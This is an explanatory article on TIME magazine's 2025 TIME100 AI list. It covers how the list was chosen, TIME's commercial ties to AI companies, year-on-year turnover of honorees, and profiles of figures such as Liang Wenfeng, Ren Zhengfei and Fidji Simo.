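# The 2025 TIME100 AI list: who was named and what the choices show about the year

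## How TIME chose the list and which themes its editors named

The TIME100 AI is TIME magazine's annual list of the 100 people it considers most influential in artificial intelligence. It is modeled on the TIME100, the magazine's older annual list of influential people from every field. TIME published the first AI list in September 2023 and the third on 28 August 2025. The editors choose people they judge to be influential, and including someone does not imply approval.

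In *How We Chose the TIME100 AI 2025* (2025), the editor's letter accompanying the list, TIME editor-in-chief Sam Jacobs traced the list's origin to OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Many people then saw for the first time that AI might compete with and exceed human abilities, and TIME wanted to show that people would decide where the technology went. That first year was anxious. In *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI*, Jacobs (2023) recalled a TIME cover asking whether AI could end humanity, and a joint statement in which hundreds of scientists and executives ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

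TIME sorts the honorees into Leaders, Innovators, Shapers and Thinkers but doesn't define these categories. In TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2025* (2026), the current web version of the list, the Leaders are nearly all heads of companies, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia. The Innovators range from the chief product officer of Anthropic, an AI company, to a researcher who studies dolphins. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and the investor Peter Thiel are both Shapers. In 2024, the Thinkers were mostly researchers and writers. The boundaries between the categories are loose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was a Leader in 2023 and 2025 but a Shaper in 2024. Steve Huffman, who runs Reddit, went from Shaper in 2024 to Leader in 2025 without changing jobs.

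A few terms recur in the profiles. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Some developers, such as China's DeepSeek, release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters so that others can run and modify the model. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Britain has renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States has renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI's acting head appears in TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2026* (2026).

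### The selection

Ayesha Javed, a TIME editor, led the 2025 selection. TIME (2025) said in its press release that its editors and reporters spent months researching candidates and asking industry leaders and "dozens of expert sources" for recommendations. The staff also reviewed the key AI stories of the past year, according to MIT Jameel Clinic's *Regina Barzilay Named to TIME’s Third Annual List of the TIME100 AI* (2025), an announcement from one honoree's institution. The editors then chose the names, and a team of eleven reporters wrote the entries with help from some of the editors.

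Jacobs gave a fuller account of the first edition, in 2023. The staff assembled hundreds of nominations, cut them down to the final group, and interviewed nearly everyone in it. Naina Bajekal, the executive editor who ran that round, wanted industry leaders, people outside the companies grappling with ethical questions, and innovators around the world applying AI to social problems. This is the closest TIME has come to publishing a criterion, though it describes a mix of people more than a standard for choosing among them. According to TIME's 2024 editor's letter, the previous year's honorees also advised on the second edition.

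An outsider could not repeat this procedure because TIME has not published its criteria or explained how it weighs, for instance, control of a chip factory against a large audience. It also does not name the people who made recommendations or the candidates it rejected, and it did not give the number of nominations for 2025.

A weakness of asking established people for names is that they tend to know other established people. The State of AI (2026), an online publication, raised this about the 2026 list, for which TIME again sought recommendations from industry figures and experts. The reviewer argued that such a list partly measures "who the field would like to see recognized", which is different from who is changing the field. The reviewer also expected the list to lag, because people become visible well after they do the work, so a search that begins with prominent people will tend to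 miss those who are about to matter. TIME's use of past honorees as advisers in 2024 may have narrowed the pool further.

The same reviewer praised the reporting. The 2026 entries contained news, including an account by the AI researcher Yann LeCun of a phone call in which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, tried to talk him out of leaving the company. The 2025 edition also had long interviews, including ones with Russell and the actor Natasha Lyonne. It named some people a technology executive would be unlikely to suggest, such as Denise Herzing of the Wild Dolphin Project and Ana Helena Ulbrich, co-founder of the health organisation NoHarm. Reporters who cover a wide range of subjects seem to have found them, though TIME does not reveal who suggested them.

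Reporting of this kind makes an entry more trustworthy about its subject, but it does much less to address the objection about the pool from which the editors chose, which still holds. The list is decent evidence that an honoree was prominent in 2025 and did roughly what the entry describes, but poor evidence that people left off it mattered less. It also doesn't distinguish between kinds of influence. In 2026, The State of AI gave the example of Liang Mong Song, whose decisions at the chipmaker SMIC limit what China can manufacture, appearing on the same list as Paris Hilton, whose remarks about AI simply reach many people.

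### What the 2025 letter stressed

Jacobs's first theme was the competition for people. He wrote that investors were putting hundreds of millions of dollars into startups on the strength of their founders, and that companies were courting leading researchers like basketball stars. Zuckerberg and other technology bosses had "reportedly offered nine-figure deals", meaning at least $100 million each, and two of Meta's recruits joined him on the list. Jacobs gave no source for the figure, and an offer is not a signed contract, so it is evidence of how fierce the bidding had become, not of what researchers earned. University of Edinburgh (2025) repeated the comparison with free agency in professional sport when announcing that one of its graduates had made the list.

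This theme suits TIME, whose best-known franchises are about individuals. Jacobs wrote that the year "further confirms our focus on people", and he made the same point in December, when TIME named "the Architects of AI" its Person of the Year. Fortune (2025) pointed out that TIME could have chosen the technology itself, as it did with the personal computer in 1982.

Jacobs next turned to money, writing that investment in computer-processing equipment was "growing at nearly four times the rate of GDP". He named no country, period or source. If he meant the United States, the period matters because American output shrank in the first quarter of 2025 and rebounded in the second. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2025) first put second-quarter growth at an annual rate of 3.0 percent. It raised the figure to 3.3 percent on the day TIME published the list, as reported in CBS News' *GDP grew faster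 in the second quarter than initially estimated* (2025), and then to 3.8 percent in its *Gross Domestic Product, 2nd Quarter 2025 (Third Estimate)* (2025). The rate for the first half of the year as a whole was only 1.2 percent, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *Second Quarter Consumer Spending Increased, Investments Decrease* (2025).

| Period in 2025 | US GDP growth (annual rate) | Equipment growth implied by "four times" |
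|---|---|---|
| First quarter, as known in August | −0.5% | No meaningful ratio |
| First half, as known in July | 1.2% | About 5% |
| Second quarter, first estimate | 3.0% | 12% |
| Second quarter, revised on 28 August | 3.3% | About 13% |
| Second quarter, third estimate | 3.8% | About 15% |

Jacobs's ratio is thus consistent with anything from modest growth in equipment spending to a boom. It also doesn't show how large the spending is. ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported that information-processing equipment contributed 0.11 percentage points of the 3.0 percent growth in the first estimate for the second quarter. That is a small share for something Jacobs called "a key driver of the global economy", but the category leaves out software and data-center buildings, and a single American quarter is a poor test of a claim about the world. In a report quoted by CBS News, Ryan Sweet, chief US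 economist at Oxford Economics, wrote that AI-related investment was propping up the growth figures. Computing investment was very probably growing faster than the rest of the economy, but nobody can check the multiple as Jacobs stated it.

Russell's estimate is easier to test. Jacobs reported Russell's view that planned spending on AI could be 25 times the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime program that built the atomic bomb. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), an interview with Russell that December, put the project's cost at about $26 billion in today's money, which would make the planned spending about $650 billion. Jacobs did not specify whose plans Russell was adding up or over how many years, so we can't tell whether the number is high or low.

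That figure now looks low. Lightsource (2026), working from company disclosures, expected the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle to reach $775–800 billion in 2026, about three times the 2024 level. Not all of that is for AI, but the total is about 30 times the cost of the Manhattan Project, up from about ten times in 2024. Russell has also raised his own figure, speaking in February 2026 of 50 times the Manhattan Project, according to *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of $3 trillion AI bubble*.

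The $26 billion figure for the bomb adjusts for prices but not for the size of the economy, which was far smaller in the 1940s, so it understates how heavy a burden the bomb was. Lightsource puts the Apollo program at about $309 billion in current money over thirteen years, so $650 billion is roughly twice the cost of Apollo. Russell does not treat the scale of the spending as a sign that it will pay off. In the December interview, he gave a 75 percent chance that the AI bubble would burst.

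Jacobs wrote that voices warning about AI had grown louder, and named Pope Leo XIV, the researcher Yoshua Bengio and the French minister Clara Chappaz. He did not measure the increase, and the names are not evidence of one, since TIME picked them. If anything, his own letters suggest the opposite. His 2023 letter discussed extinction at length, while the 2025 letter does not mention it and devotes a few lines to the warnings, following a long passage on talent and capital.

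His last theme was artists working with AI. Refik Anadol made the 2025 cover by having his AI system reimagine more than 5,000 old TIME covers, and Jacobs quoted Lyonne's view of the technology: "Best we dive in, I think." Artists had also appeared on TIME's 2023 list, including the musicians Grimes and Holly Herndon and several visual artists.

The change is sharper from the 2024 letter, which Jacobs built around a disagreement between two honorees. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, was enthusiastic about bringing AI to billions of users, while Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, was alarmed that so much depended on a handful of large companies. Jacobs agreed with her at least on the facts, writing that startups could not get the money and computing power they needed without the technology giants. He also reported that the departure of several senior safety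 staff from OpenAI had raised concern about how fast the industry was moving.

By 2025 Jacobs treated the concentration of power as a given, and he did not mention the departures from OpenAI again. He called the spending "a historic deployment of capital" and thought it was too soon to tell whether it was for better or worse. He listed some of the people deciding where the money went, including Altman, Masayoshi Son of the investment group SoftBank, Elon Musk of xAI, the White House adviser David Sacks and the European Commission's Henna Virkkunen. He described them as joining the TIME100 AI community that year, although Altman, Son and Musk had been on earlier lists. By his count, only 16 of the 2025 honorees had appeared before.

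### TIME's business ties

TIME has commercial relationships with several companies whose people it ranks. Jacobs disclosed the closest of them in 2023. TIME's owners and co-chairs, Marc and Lynne Benioff, had invested in AI startups, and Salesforce, the software company where Marc Benioff is chief executive, had invested in AI companies. Jacobs added that TIME had disclosed these investments where relevant. His 2025 letter contains no such disclosure. Salesforce had an honoree in each of the first three years: Clara Shih in 2023, Silvio Savarese in 2024 and Adam Evans in 2025. It was not unusual in this, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia also had one every year. According to TIME's 2024 press release, the magazine also moderated a series of talks at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference, and handed out a special edition of the AI issue there.

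TIME signed a multiyear agreement with OpenAI in June 2024. According to OpenAI's *Strategic Content Partnership with TIME* (2024), OpenAI gets TIME's current journalism and 101-year archive, ChatGPT cites and links to TIME's articles, and TIME gets access to OpenAI's technology to build new products. The announcement says OpenAI will use the content to enhance its products, and Axios' *Time strikes licensing deal with OpenAI* (2024) specifies training language models as one use of the archive. Jacobs mentioned the partnership in the 2025 letter and credited such deals with making TIME one of the sources ChatGPT cites most. He also announced audio briefings made with Scale AI, a data company whose former chief executive, Alexandr Wang, was on the list as one of Meta's new hires.

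TIME held a dinner for the honorees in San Francisco on 13 October 2025, with PepsiCo as the main sponsor and Cognizant, General Catalyst and Qualcomm as second-tier sponsors. The chief executives of Cognizant and Qualcomm, Ravi Kumar S and Cristiano Amon, were both among that year's Leaders. TIME named the sponsors in the same press release as the list, so the sponsorships were in place by the time it was published. Cognizant had been the main sponsor in 2024, but nobody from the company was on that year's list. That does not fit a simple exchange of money for a place, although a sceptic could answer that the reward came a year late.

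The last tie involves two of the reporters, Harry Booth and Tharin Pillay, who joined TIME through the Tarbell fellowship, a program for early-career journalists. In the credits to the 2024 list, TIME disclosed that most of the program's money came from Open Philanthropy, and added that it "maintains editorial independence from Open Philanthropy and the Tarbell Fellowship". Open Philanthropy funds AI safety work among other causes, and its president, Cari Tuna, was a 2024 honoree. The credits in the current web version of the 2025 list have no such note, although Booth and Pillay wrote 19 of the 47 entries under Leaders and Innovators. Many of those 19 are about company heads, including Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang, which is some evidence that the funding did not tilt their assignments toward safety researchers.

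No public evidence links any of these relationships to anyone's selection. The State of AI's reviewer was uneasy about how much business TIME does with the industry but had seen nothing to suggest that sponsors affect the selection. TIME's 2024 statement of independence covers only the fellowship and its funder, not TIME's owners, its sponsors or the AI companies it works with. An outsider would need the shortlist, including the candidates the editors rejected, to test for an effect, but TIME has not released it.

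## What a count of the names shows against the other years

TIME does not publish its shortlist, but readers can count the names on each year's list and compare them. An entry can name more than one person, so the number of entries may differ from the number of people. Saffron Huang and Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project share an entry on the 2024 list, which therefore has 99 entries and 100 people. The 2025 list has 100 entries, and Alexandr Wang and Nat Friedman of Meta share one of them, so it names at least 101 people. The counts below are of people unless otherwise noted, with each person classified by the main job TIME gave for them that year.

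The 2024 counts cover everyone on the list. The 2025 counts cover all the Leaders and Innovators but only 30 of the 53 entries under Shapers and Thinkers, so the figures for those two categories are minimums. For 2023, only the counts for Leaders and Innovators are complete enough to compare.

### The 2025 roster

| Category | Entries | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | 23 | Sam Altman, Fidji Simo (OpenAI); Dario Amodei (Anthropic); Elon Musk (xAI); Mark Zuckerberg, Alexandr Wang and Nat Friedman (Meta); Andy Jassy (Amazon); Jensen Huang (Nvidia); C.C. Wei (TSMC); Rene Haas (Arm); Cristiano Amon (Qualcomm); Masayoshi Son (SoftBank); Liang Wenfeng (DeepSeek); Ren Zhengfei (Huawei); Wang Xingxing (Unitree Robotics); Matthew Prince (Cloudflare); Steve Huffman (Reddit); David Holz (Midjourney); Adam Evans (Salesforce); Ravi Kumar S (Cognizant); Amnon Shashua (Mobileye); Strive Masiyiwa (Cassava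 Technologies); Allie K. Miller (Open Machine) |
| Innovators | 24 | Natasha Lyonne (Asteria Film Co.); Refik Anadol (artist); Rick Rubin (music producer); Mike Krieger (Anthropic); Alex Blania (Tools for Humanity); Maithra Raghu (Samaya AI); Mati Staniszewski (ElevenLabs); Peggy Johnson (Agility Robotics); James Peng (Pony.ai); Tareq Amin (Humain); Mfikeyi Makayi (KoBold Metals Africa); Sam Rodriques (FutureHouse); Andy Parsons (Adobe); Navrina Singh (Credo AI); David Ha (Sakana AI); Edwin Chen (Surge AI); Priya Donti (MIT); Alan Descoins (Tryolabs); Kakul Srivastava (Splice); Brandon Tseng (Shield AI); Denise Herzing (Wild Dolphin Project); Mitesh Khapra (IIT Madras); Ana Helena Ulbrich (NoHarm); Jeff Leek (Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center) |
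| Shapers | 28 | Including Stuart Russell (International Association for Safe and Ethical AI); Fei-Fei Li (Stanford, World Labs); Peter Thiel (Founders Fund); Joshua Kushner (Thrive Capital); David Sacks (White House); Jeffrey Kessler (US Commerce Department); Marsha Blackburn (US Senate); Henna Virkkunen (European Commission); Clara Chappaz (France); Peter Kyle, Oliver Ilott (Britain); Abhishek Singh (India); Bosun Tijani (Nigeria); Paula Ingabire (Rwanda); Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan (UAE); Chris Lehane (OpenAI); Chase Lochmiller (Crusoe Energy); Bruce Reed (Common Sense Media); Randi Weingarten (American Federation of Teachers); Milagros Miceli (Data Workers' Inquiry); Ed Newton-Rex (Fairly Trained); Elliston Berry (activist) |
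| Thinkers | 25 | Including Pope Leo XIV; Cynthia Breazeal (MIT) |
| Shapers or Thinkers | | Yoshua Bengio (Mila); Joanne Jang (OpenAI); Regina Barzilay (MIT); Latanya Sweeney (Harvard); Benjamin Rosman (computer scientist); Megan Garcia (bereaved mother) |

Most of these names come from TIME itself, including the 8 September issue that printed the list (TIME, 2025). The number of Thinkers comes from Catholic News Agency's *Pope Leo XIV listed in Time magazine’s ‘Most Influential People’* (2025), and subtracting it leaves 28 entries for the Shapers. MIT RAISE (2025) gives Breazeal's category. Harvard University's *Latanya Sweeney on Time magazine’s list of 100 Most Influential People* (2025) confirms that Sweeney is on the list but does not give her category.

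News coverage is a useful check but a poor substitute for the list. *The Europeans who made Time magazine's most influential people in AI* (Desmarais, 2025) mentioned Garcia, whose 14-year-old son took his own life after falling in love with a chatbot. It ended its survey of Europeans with Ilott, "rounding out Europe's representation", but left out Kyle, who was Britain's technology secretary.

### How many people came back

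Wu (2024), in *TIME reveals the 2024 TIME100 AI list highlighting key figures*, reported that 91 of the 2024 honorees were new, so nine had been on the first list. Jacobs counted 16 returning honorees in 2025. The number of people who could return had also grown, from the 100 on the 2023 list to about 191 across the first two lists, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that TIME is becoming more likely to name the same people again.

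| List | Earlier honorees | Returned | Share of earlier honorees who returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 | 9 | 9% |
| 2025 | 191 | 16 | 8.4% |

The rate barely moved. If it had stayed at exactly 9 percent, 17 people would have returned in 2025 instead of 16.

Comparing the lists identifies 13 of the 16. Ten are Leaders: Altman, Amodei, Friedman, Huang, Huffman, Musk, Son, Wang, Wei and Zuckerberg. The other three are Bengio, Sheikh Tahnoun and Li. Princeton University's *TIME magazine’s TIME100 artificial intelligence list honors six Princetonians* (2023) places Li on the first list. Ten of the 24 Leaders had been on an earlier list, compared with at most three of the 24 Innovators. TIME replaces nearly everyone, but it is much less likely to replace the heads of very large companies.

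Musk, Wang and Li were not on the 2024 list, but the other ten identified returning honorees were. Three more returning honorees remain unidentified, so between 10 and 13 of the 100 people honored in 2024 were named again in 2025. That is slightly more than the nine of 100 who returned the year before, but I wouldn't draw any conclusions from a difference of one to four people.

The low rate is partly a matter of policy. TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2024* (2024) described that edition as featuring "the best new additions to our community of AI leaders". An editor looking for additions has a reason to pass over people already listed, even if they are still influential. TIME's treatment of the heads of the largest companies fits this. The Leaders in TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2023* (2023) did not include the chief executives of Google, Microsoft or Meta.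 TIME made all three Leaders in 2024, then kept Zuckerberg in 2025 and dropped Sundar Pichai and Satya Nadella from the category. It is unlikely that Pichai, the head of Google, became influential in AI only in 2024 and stopped being influential a year later.

### New people in the same seats

Many of the new names in 2025 took over a subject that someone else had represented in 2024. Some of the pairings below are loose, but there are too many to be a coincidence.

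| Subject | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Thierry Breton | Henna Virkkunen |
| Indian government | Ashwini Vaishnaw | Abhishek Singh |
| US Senate | Martin Heinrich | Marsha Blackburn |
| American teachers' unions | Becky Pringle | Randi Weingarten |
| Campaigns against deepfakes | Francesca Mani | Elliston Berry |
| Conditions of data workers and moderators | Mophat Okinyi, Kauna Malgwi | Milagros Miceli |
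| Amazon | Rohit Prasad | Andy Jassy |
| ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company | Piotr Dabkowski | Mati Staniszewski |
| Military technology startups | Palmer Luckey | Brandon Tseng |
| Driverless taxis | Tekedra Mawakana | James Peng |

Some of these swaps reflect real changes. Breton had left the Commission, and four Washington officials from the 2024 list (Gina Raimondo, Arati Prabhakar, Lina Khan and Elizabeth Kelly) left government around the change of administration in early 2025. Sacks and Kessler came in with the new administration. Other swaps reflect only an editor's wish for a fresh name. Dabkowski and Staniszewski founded ElevenLabs together, and TIME picked one of them each year. Jassy was already running Amazon when TIME picked his head scientist instead.

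The turnover figures are a bad measure of how fast the field is changing, because a list on which more than four-fifths of the people are new can still cover mostly the same companies, governments and complaints.

### Which jobs the honorees held

The Leaders and Innovators categories can be compared directly across the list's first three years. This table groups investors with companies, and nonprofits and hospitals with universities.

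| Leaders and Innovators | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the two categories | 48 | 40 | 48 |
| Companies and investment firms | 36 | 33 | 39 |
| Government | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Artists, writers and performers | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Universities, hospitals and nonprofits | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| At organizations based in China (also counted above) | 2 | 3 | 4 |

All 24 people under Leaders in 2025 held company posts. The 2023 Leaders also all came from companies, investment firms or, in one case, a corporate research institute. In 2024, three of the 15 Leaders worked elsewhere: Zhuang Rongwen, who directs China's internet regulator, Cari Tuna of Open Philanthropy, and Faisal Al Bannai, who runs Abu Dhabi's technology research council. Because 2024 was the exception, the change in 2025 is weak evidence that power moved from governments and funders to companies that year.

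TIME still named officials in 2025, putting at least 11 under Shapers. The 2024 list had 18 officials and legislators, counting safety-institute staff, but this count leaves out 23 of the 2025 entries, so the difference isn't evidence of a fall.

Jacobs made artists a theme of his 2025 letter, but the theme seems to rest on a few prominent people. The same two categories included three artists in 2025 (Lyonne, Anadol and Rubin), down from nine in 2023, when the writer Ted Chiang and the filmmaker Lilly Wachowski were among them.

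The Chinese numbers rise every year but are very small. The whole 2024 list had five people at Chinese organizations, including Zhuang and two academics, Andrew Yao and Zhang Linghan. The four identified in 2025 (Liang Wenfeng, Ren, Wang Xingxing and Peng) all run companies. The rise is much clearer in 2026, when TIME's Leaders and Innovators include eight people from Chinese companies (ByteDance, Huawei, Alibaba, SMIC, BYD, Moonshot AI, AgiBot and Zhipu). They make up about 16 percent of the 51 people in those two categories, roughly double the 2025 share. The increase probably reflects a real change in Chinese AI, though editors may also be catching up with companies they had been slow to notice.

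The strangest gap in 2025 is that none of the 48 Leaders and Innovators worked for Google or Microsoft. The same categories included four people from the two companies in 2023 and five in 2024. On the 2025 list as a whole, OpenAI had at least four people and Meta had three. The gap can't reflect the two companies' weight in the industry, because Google's parent and Microsoft are among the five companies whose enormous capital spending Lightsource added up. The editors seem to have followed the year's news, in which Meta's hiring and OpenAI's expansion were bigger stories.

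Jacobs's 2025 letter did not mention the Benioffs' interests, but TIME disclosed some of them beside individual entries in the print issue. Footnotes there named Salesforce as an investor in Anthropic, OpenAI, Adobe and ElevenLabs, among others.

### Safety institutes and safety researchers

Four people on the 2024 list came from the AI safety institutes. Kelly directed the American one. Geoffrey Irving was research director of the British one, Jade Leung was its chief technology officer, and Matt Clifford was vice-chair of its advisory board. The 2025 list had at least one, Oliver Ilott, who directed the British institute.

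Ilott and Leung are another case of TIME honoring one colleague in 2024 and another in 2025. Together they signed *Our First Year*, the institute's account of its first year. Clifford, an earlier honoree, appears in 2025 only in Kyle's entry, where TIME credits Kyle with presenting an AI plan that Clifford had drafted.

Kelly has no known counterpart on the 2025 list. Her institute belonged to the Commerce Department, and the department's official on that list, Kessler, works on export controls and chip smuggling. The American institute was represented again in 2026, when TIME named its acting head, Arvind Raman, among the Leaders. The first list came out in September 2023, before either institute existed, but it included Ian Hogarth, chair of the task force that became the British institute.

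The 2024 Thinkers also included several people who study the risks of advanced AI outside government. Jan Leike and Chris Olah worked at Anthropic, Beth Barnes at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and Katja Grace at AI Impacts. Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI, and Bengio was at Mila, the Quebec research center he founded. Bengio returned in 2025. Only three returning honorees remain unidentified, so at most three of the other five and the four institute staff combined could have returned.

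At least six of those nine people therefore dropped off in a single year. That does not by itself show that TIME paid less attention to safety. Other returning and new honorees worked on the same problems, most obviously Russell, and the uncounted Thinkers may include more. Almost everyone else also dropped off the list, so it is not surprising that safety researchers did too.

### What TIME chose next

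In December 2025, less than four months after the list, TIME named "the Architects of AI" its Person of the Year. This much smaller group gives a rough test of the August choices. *The Architects of AI* (Campbell, 2025) credited them with driving the economy and shaping geopolitics. Campbell had also written several of the August entries, so the two judgments came partly from the same staff.

One of the covers showed eight people, whom DW identifies as Zuckerberg, Musk, Huang, Altman, Amodei, Li, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD. The first six had been on the August list. TIME probably left Hassabis and Su off that list, since they were not among its Leaders or Innovators, the categories in which TIME had placed them in 2024, and could only have appeared as Shapers or Thinkers.

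The eight people chosen for their importance to the year included two whom TIME had apparently left off its list of 100. It seems unlikely that either became so much more important between August and December. The simpler explanation is that TIME had to find dozens of new people for the August list but could put familiar people on the Person of the Year cover. All eight had appeared on at least one TIME100 AI list.

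TIME published its next list on 27 August 2026. Of the 24 Leaders in 2025, only Altman, Musk and Dario Amodei were Leaders again, and none of the others moved to the Innovators. Altman now shared his entry with OpenAI colleagues Mark Chen and Greg Brockman, and Amodei shared his with his sister Daniela, as he had in 2023. Other 2025 honorees may have reappeared among the Shapers and Thinkers.

Huang had been a Leader in each of the first three years, and Nvidia had passed a $4 trillion valuation in July 2025, but in 2026 he was neither a Leader nor an Innovator. Zuckerberg, another of the December "Architects", was also in neither category.

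People who leave these categories can also return. Brockman, Daniela Amodei and Google DeepMind's Lila Ibrahim were Leaders in 2023, and Liang Rubo of ByteDance and Andrew Feldman of the chip company Cerebras were on the 2024 list. None of the five was a Leader or Innovator in 2025, but all were in 2026. TIME also continued that year to replace people with others from the same company. He Tingbo took Ren's place for Huawei, and Amazon's places went to Matt Garman, who runs its cloud business, and Jeff Bezos, its founder.

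## What the profiles say about company leaders, from DeepSeek to OpenAI

Only the profiles give TIME's reasons for choosing each person, and most are very short. In the print issue, Sam Altman got about 80 words, while Matthew Prince of the internet security company Cloudflare and Joanne Jang of OpenAI got long profiles with interviews. Many of the short entries quote nobody, or quote only something the subject had already published. The reporters may still have spoken to these subjects, but readers learn little from the entries that the companies had not already announced.

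### The founders from China

DeepSeek, Liang Wenfeng's company, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. Harry Booth, who wrote Liang's profile, called R1 the first open-weight model to challenge OpenAI's newest release.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained its R1 model. An earlier version, R1-Zero, reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, the researchers first collected thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to improve R1's reasoning and keep it to one language. Next they had the model produce many answers, kept the good ones, and trained it on those together with ordinary writing. A second round of reinforcement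 learning aimed to make it more helpful and less harmful.

The leading American companies mostly kept their models closed and sold access to them. Because R1 was open-weight, people could download it and run it without using DeepSeek's own service. By August OpenAI had released open-weight models too.

Headlines focused on a training cost of $6 million. The number came from DeepSeek's December 2024 report on V3, the general model from which it made R1. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 an hour for about 2.8 million hours of chip time, or $5.6 million in total. This covered V3's final training run but not the earlier research and experiments or the later work of turning V3 into R1. Booth pointed out that it also excluded salaries and a chip cluster that the research firm SemiAnalysis priced at roughly $1.6 billion.

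The cluster cost more than 250 times the $6 million headline figure, but that comparison is unfair to DeepSeek, which could use the same chips for many models. A fair comparison would set the $6 million against the cost of a single training run at OpenAI, which OpenAI hasn't published. TIME had been less careful in April, when Campbell (2025), in *Liang Wenfeng*, credited DeepSeek with rivaling ChatGPT on a fraction of the advanced chips. EHangzhou's *Hangzhou tech company CEOs make TIME100 AI list* (2025), on the city government's English-language site, repeated TIME's account of the $6 million without Booth's correction.

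A week after R1's release, Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value, which Campbell called the largest drop for a single company in American stock-market history. EHangzhou's figure of $1 trillion is for the wider fall in technology stocks. The crash is good evidence that R1 surprised investors. But because Nvidia's value passed $4 trillion in July, the crash is poor evidence that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips.

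American companies used R1 as a lobbying argument in Washington. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy and another honoree, told the White House in March that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing", and argued for lighter regulation, from which OpenAI stood to gain.

Liang had given only two media interviews in the two years before R1, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, so the remarks to investors that leaked in July 2026 are unusually interesting. However, *#梁文鋒 新聞*, a page from the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網, says only that they are widely believed to be his. In *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, Li (2026) reported Liang's estimate that China was six to 18 months behind the US, mainly because it lacked computing power, not talent. Liang also thought Huawei could end China's dependence on Nvidia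 within a year, according to TechNews' *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (2026).

DeepSeek suspended a funding round after the leak, then restarted it, seeking 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) at a valuation ten times as large. The round closed by November, with the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL among the investors. Outside money doesn't seem to have changed Liang's aim. Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang was still committed to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do almost any task at least as well as a person.

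Ren Zhengfei's profile is relevant to Liang's prediction about Huawei. Charlie Campbell wrote that Huawei's Ascend 910C chip "reportedly" achieves up to 60 percent of the performance of Nvidia's H100 in inference, which means running a trained model. He named no source or test. The figure is a best case and excludes training, which requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks. The H100 also dated from 2022, and Nvidia was already selling the faster Blackwell generation, so Huawei was further behind Nvidia's best than the 60 percent suggests. *《时代》周刊年度AI百人榜出炉,任正非、梁文锋、王兴兴等入选* (Dute News, 2025) reproduced a longer version of the entry, which wrongly described the H100 as Nvidia's latest.

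Huawei partly made up for weaker chips by using more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend chips. If each does 60 percent of the work of an H100 and linking them doesn't slow them down, the system would match about 230 H100s. The company had been on an American trade blacklist since 2019, as Fortune's *Ren Zhengfei* (2025) recounts, and still reported revenue of more than $118 billion in 2024. Most of that revenue is unrelated to AI chips, so it shows that Huawei survived the sanctions but not how well its chips compete.

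Wang Xingxing spoke to TIME. His company, Unitree Robotics, became famous in January 2025 when dozens of its robots danced in unison on China's most-watched television show. Unitree says it has two-thirds of the market for robot dogs and makes the world's best-selling humanoid robot. Half its sales come from abroad, where its cheap, durable machines are popular with roboticists. Wang hopes AI will let robots do chores, such as cleaning an unfamiliar room, without being programmed for each task.

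In June 2025 Wang put Unitree's annual revenue at more than 1 billion yuan, about $140 million, according to Dute News. When the company went public in Shanghai on 19 August 2026, its shares were issued at 150.8 yuan and opened at 1,100. The opening price valued Unitree at 445 billion yuan, about 400 times the revenue he had announced 14 months earlier. Revenue may have grown a lot since then, but investors were probably paying more for the household robots he described than for the robot dogs.

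James Peng's entry is mostly about his driverless taxi company's plan to have more than 1,000 vehicles by the end of 2025. The company, Pony.ai, was worth about $5 billion and had expanded from China into Europe, East Asia and the Middle East. Campbell did not say how many vehicles it had in August, so readers could not judge how ambitious the plan was.

The four profiles suggest that Chinese companies could compete with American ones in models and robots while still depending on chips they could not buy freely or yet match. Fortune's *Liang Wenfeng* (2025) argued that DeepSeek's success undercut the case for American export controls. The leaked remarks point the other way, because if a shortage of computing power explains most of the gap, the controls were probably slowing Chinese labs, even though they did not stop DeepSeek from producing R1. But the profiles cover four successful companies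 that TIME's editors picked, so they don't show how typical those companies were.

### Executives with new jobs at the frontier labs

OpenAI announced in May 2025 that Fidji Simo, then head of the grocery-delivery company Instacart, would become its first CEO of Applications (Smith, 2025, *Instacart boss Fidji Simo was the first member of her family*). According to Fortune's *Fidji Simo*, this effectively split OpenAI in two, with research and computing on one side and everything that reaches the public on the other. Booth wrote that OpenAI estimated it had lost $5 billion in 2024 and wanted Simo to make it profitable by turning research into products.

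Simo told TIME that the power AI gives people should not be "concentrated for a few". eWeek reported that she had earlier warned more bluntly that AI could further concentrate wealth and power among people who already have money and connections. Her appointment shows OpenAI's direction more clearly than either remark, since she had previously helped turn Facebook into an advertising business. She took medical leave in spring 2026, and Fortune now gives her title as CEO of AGI Deployment.

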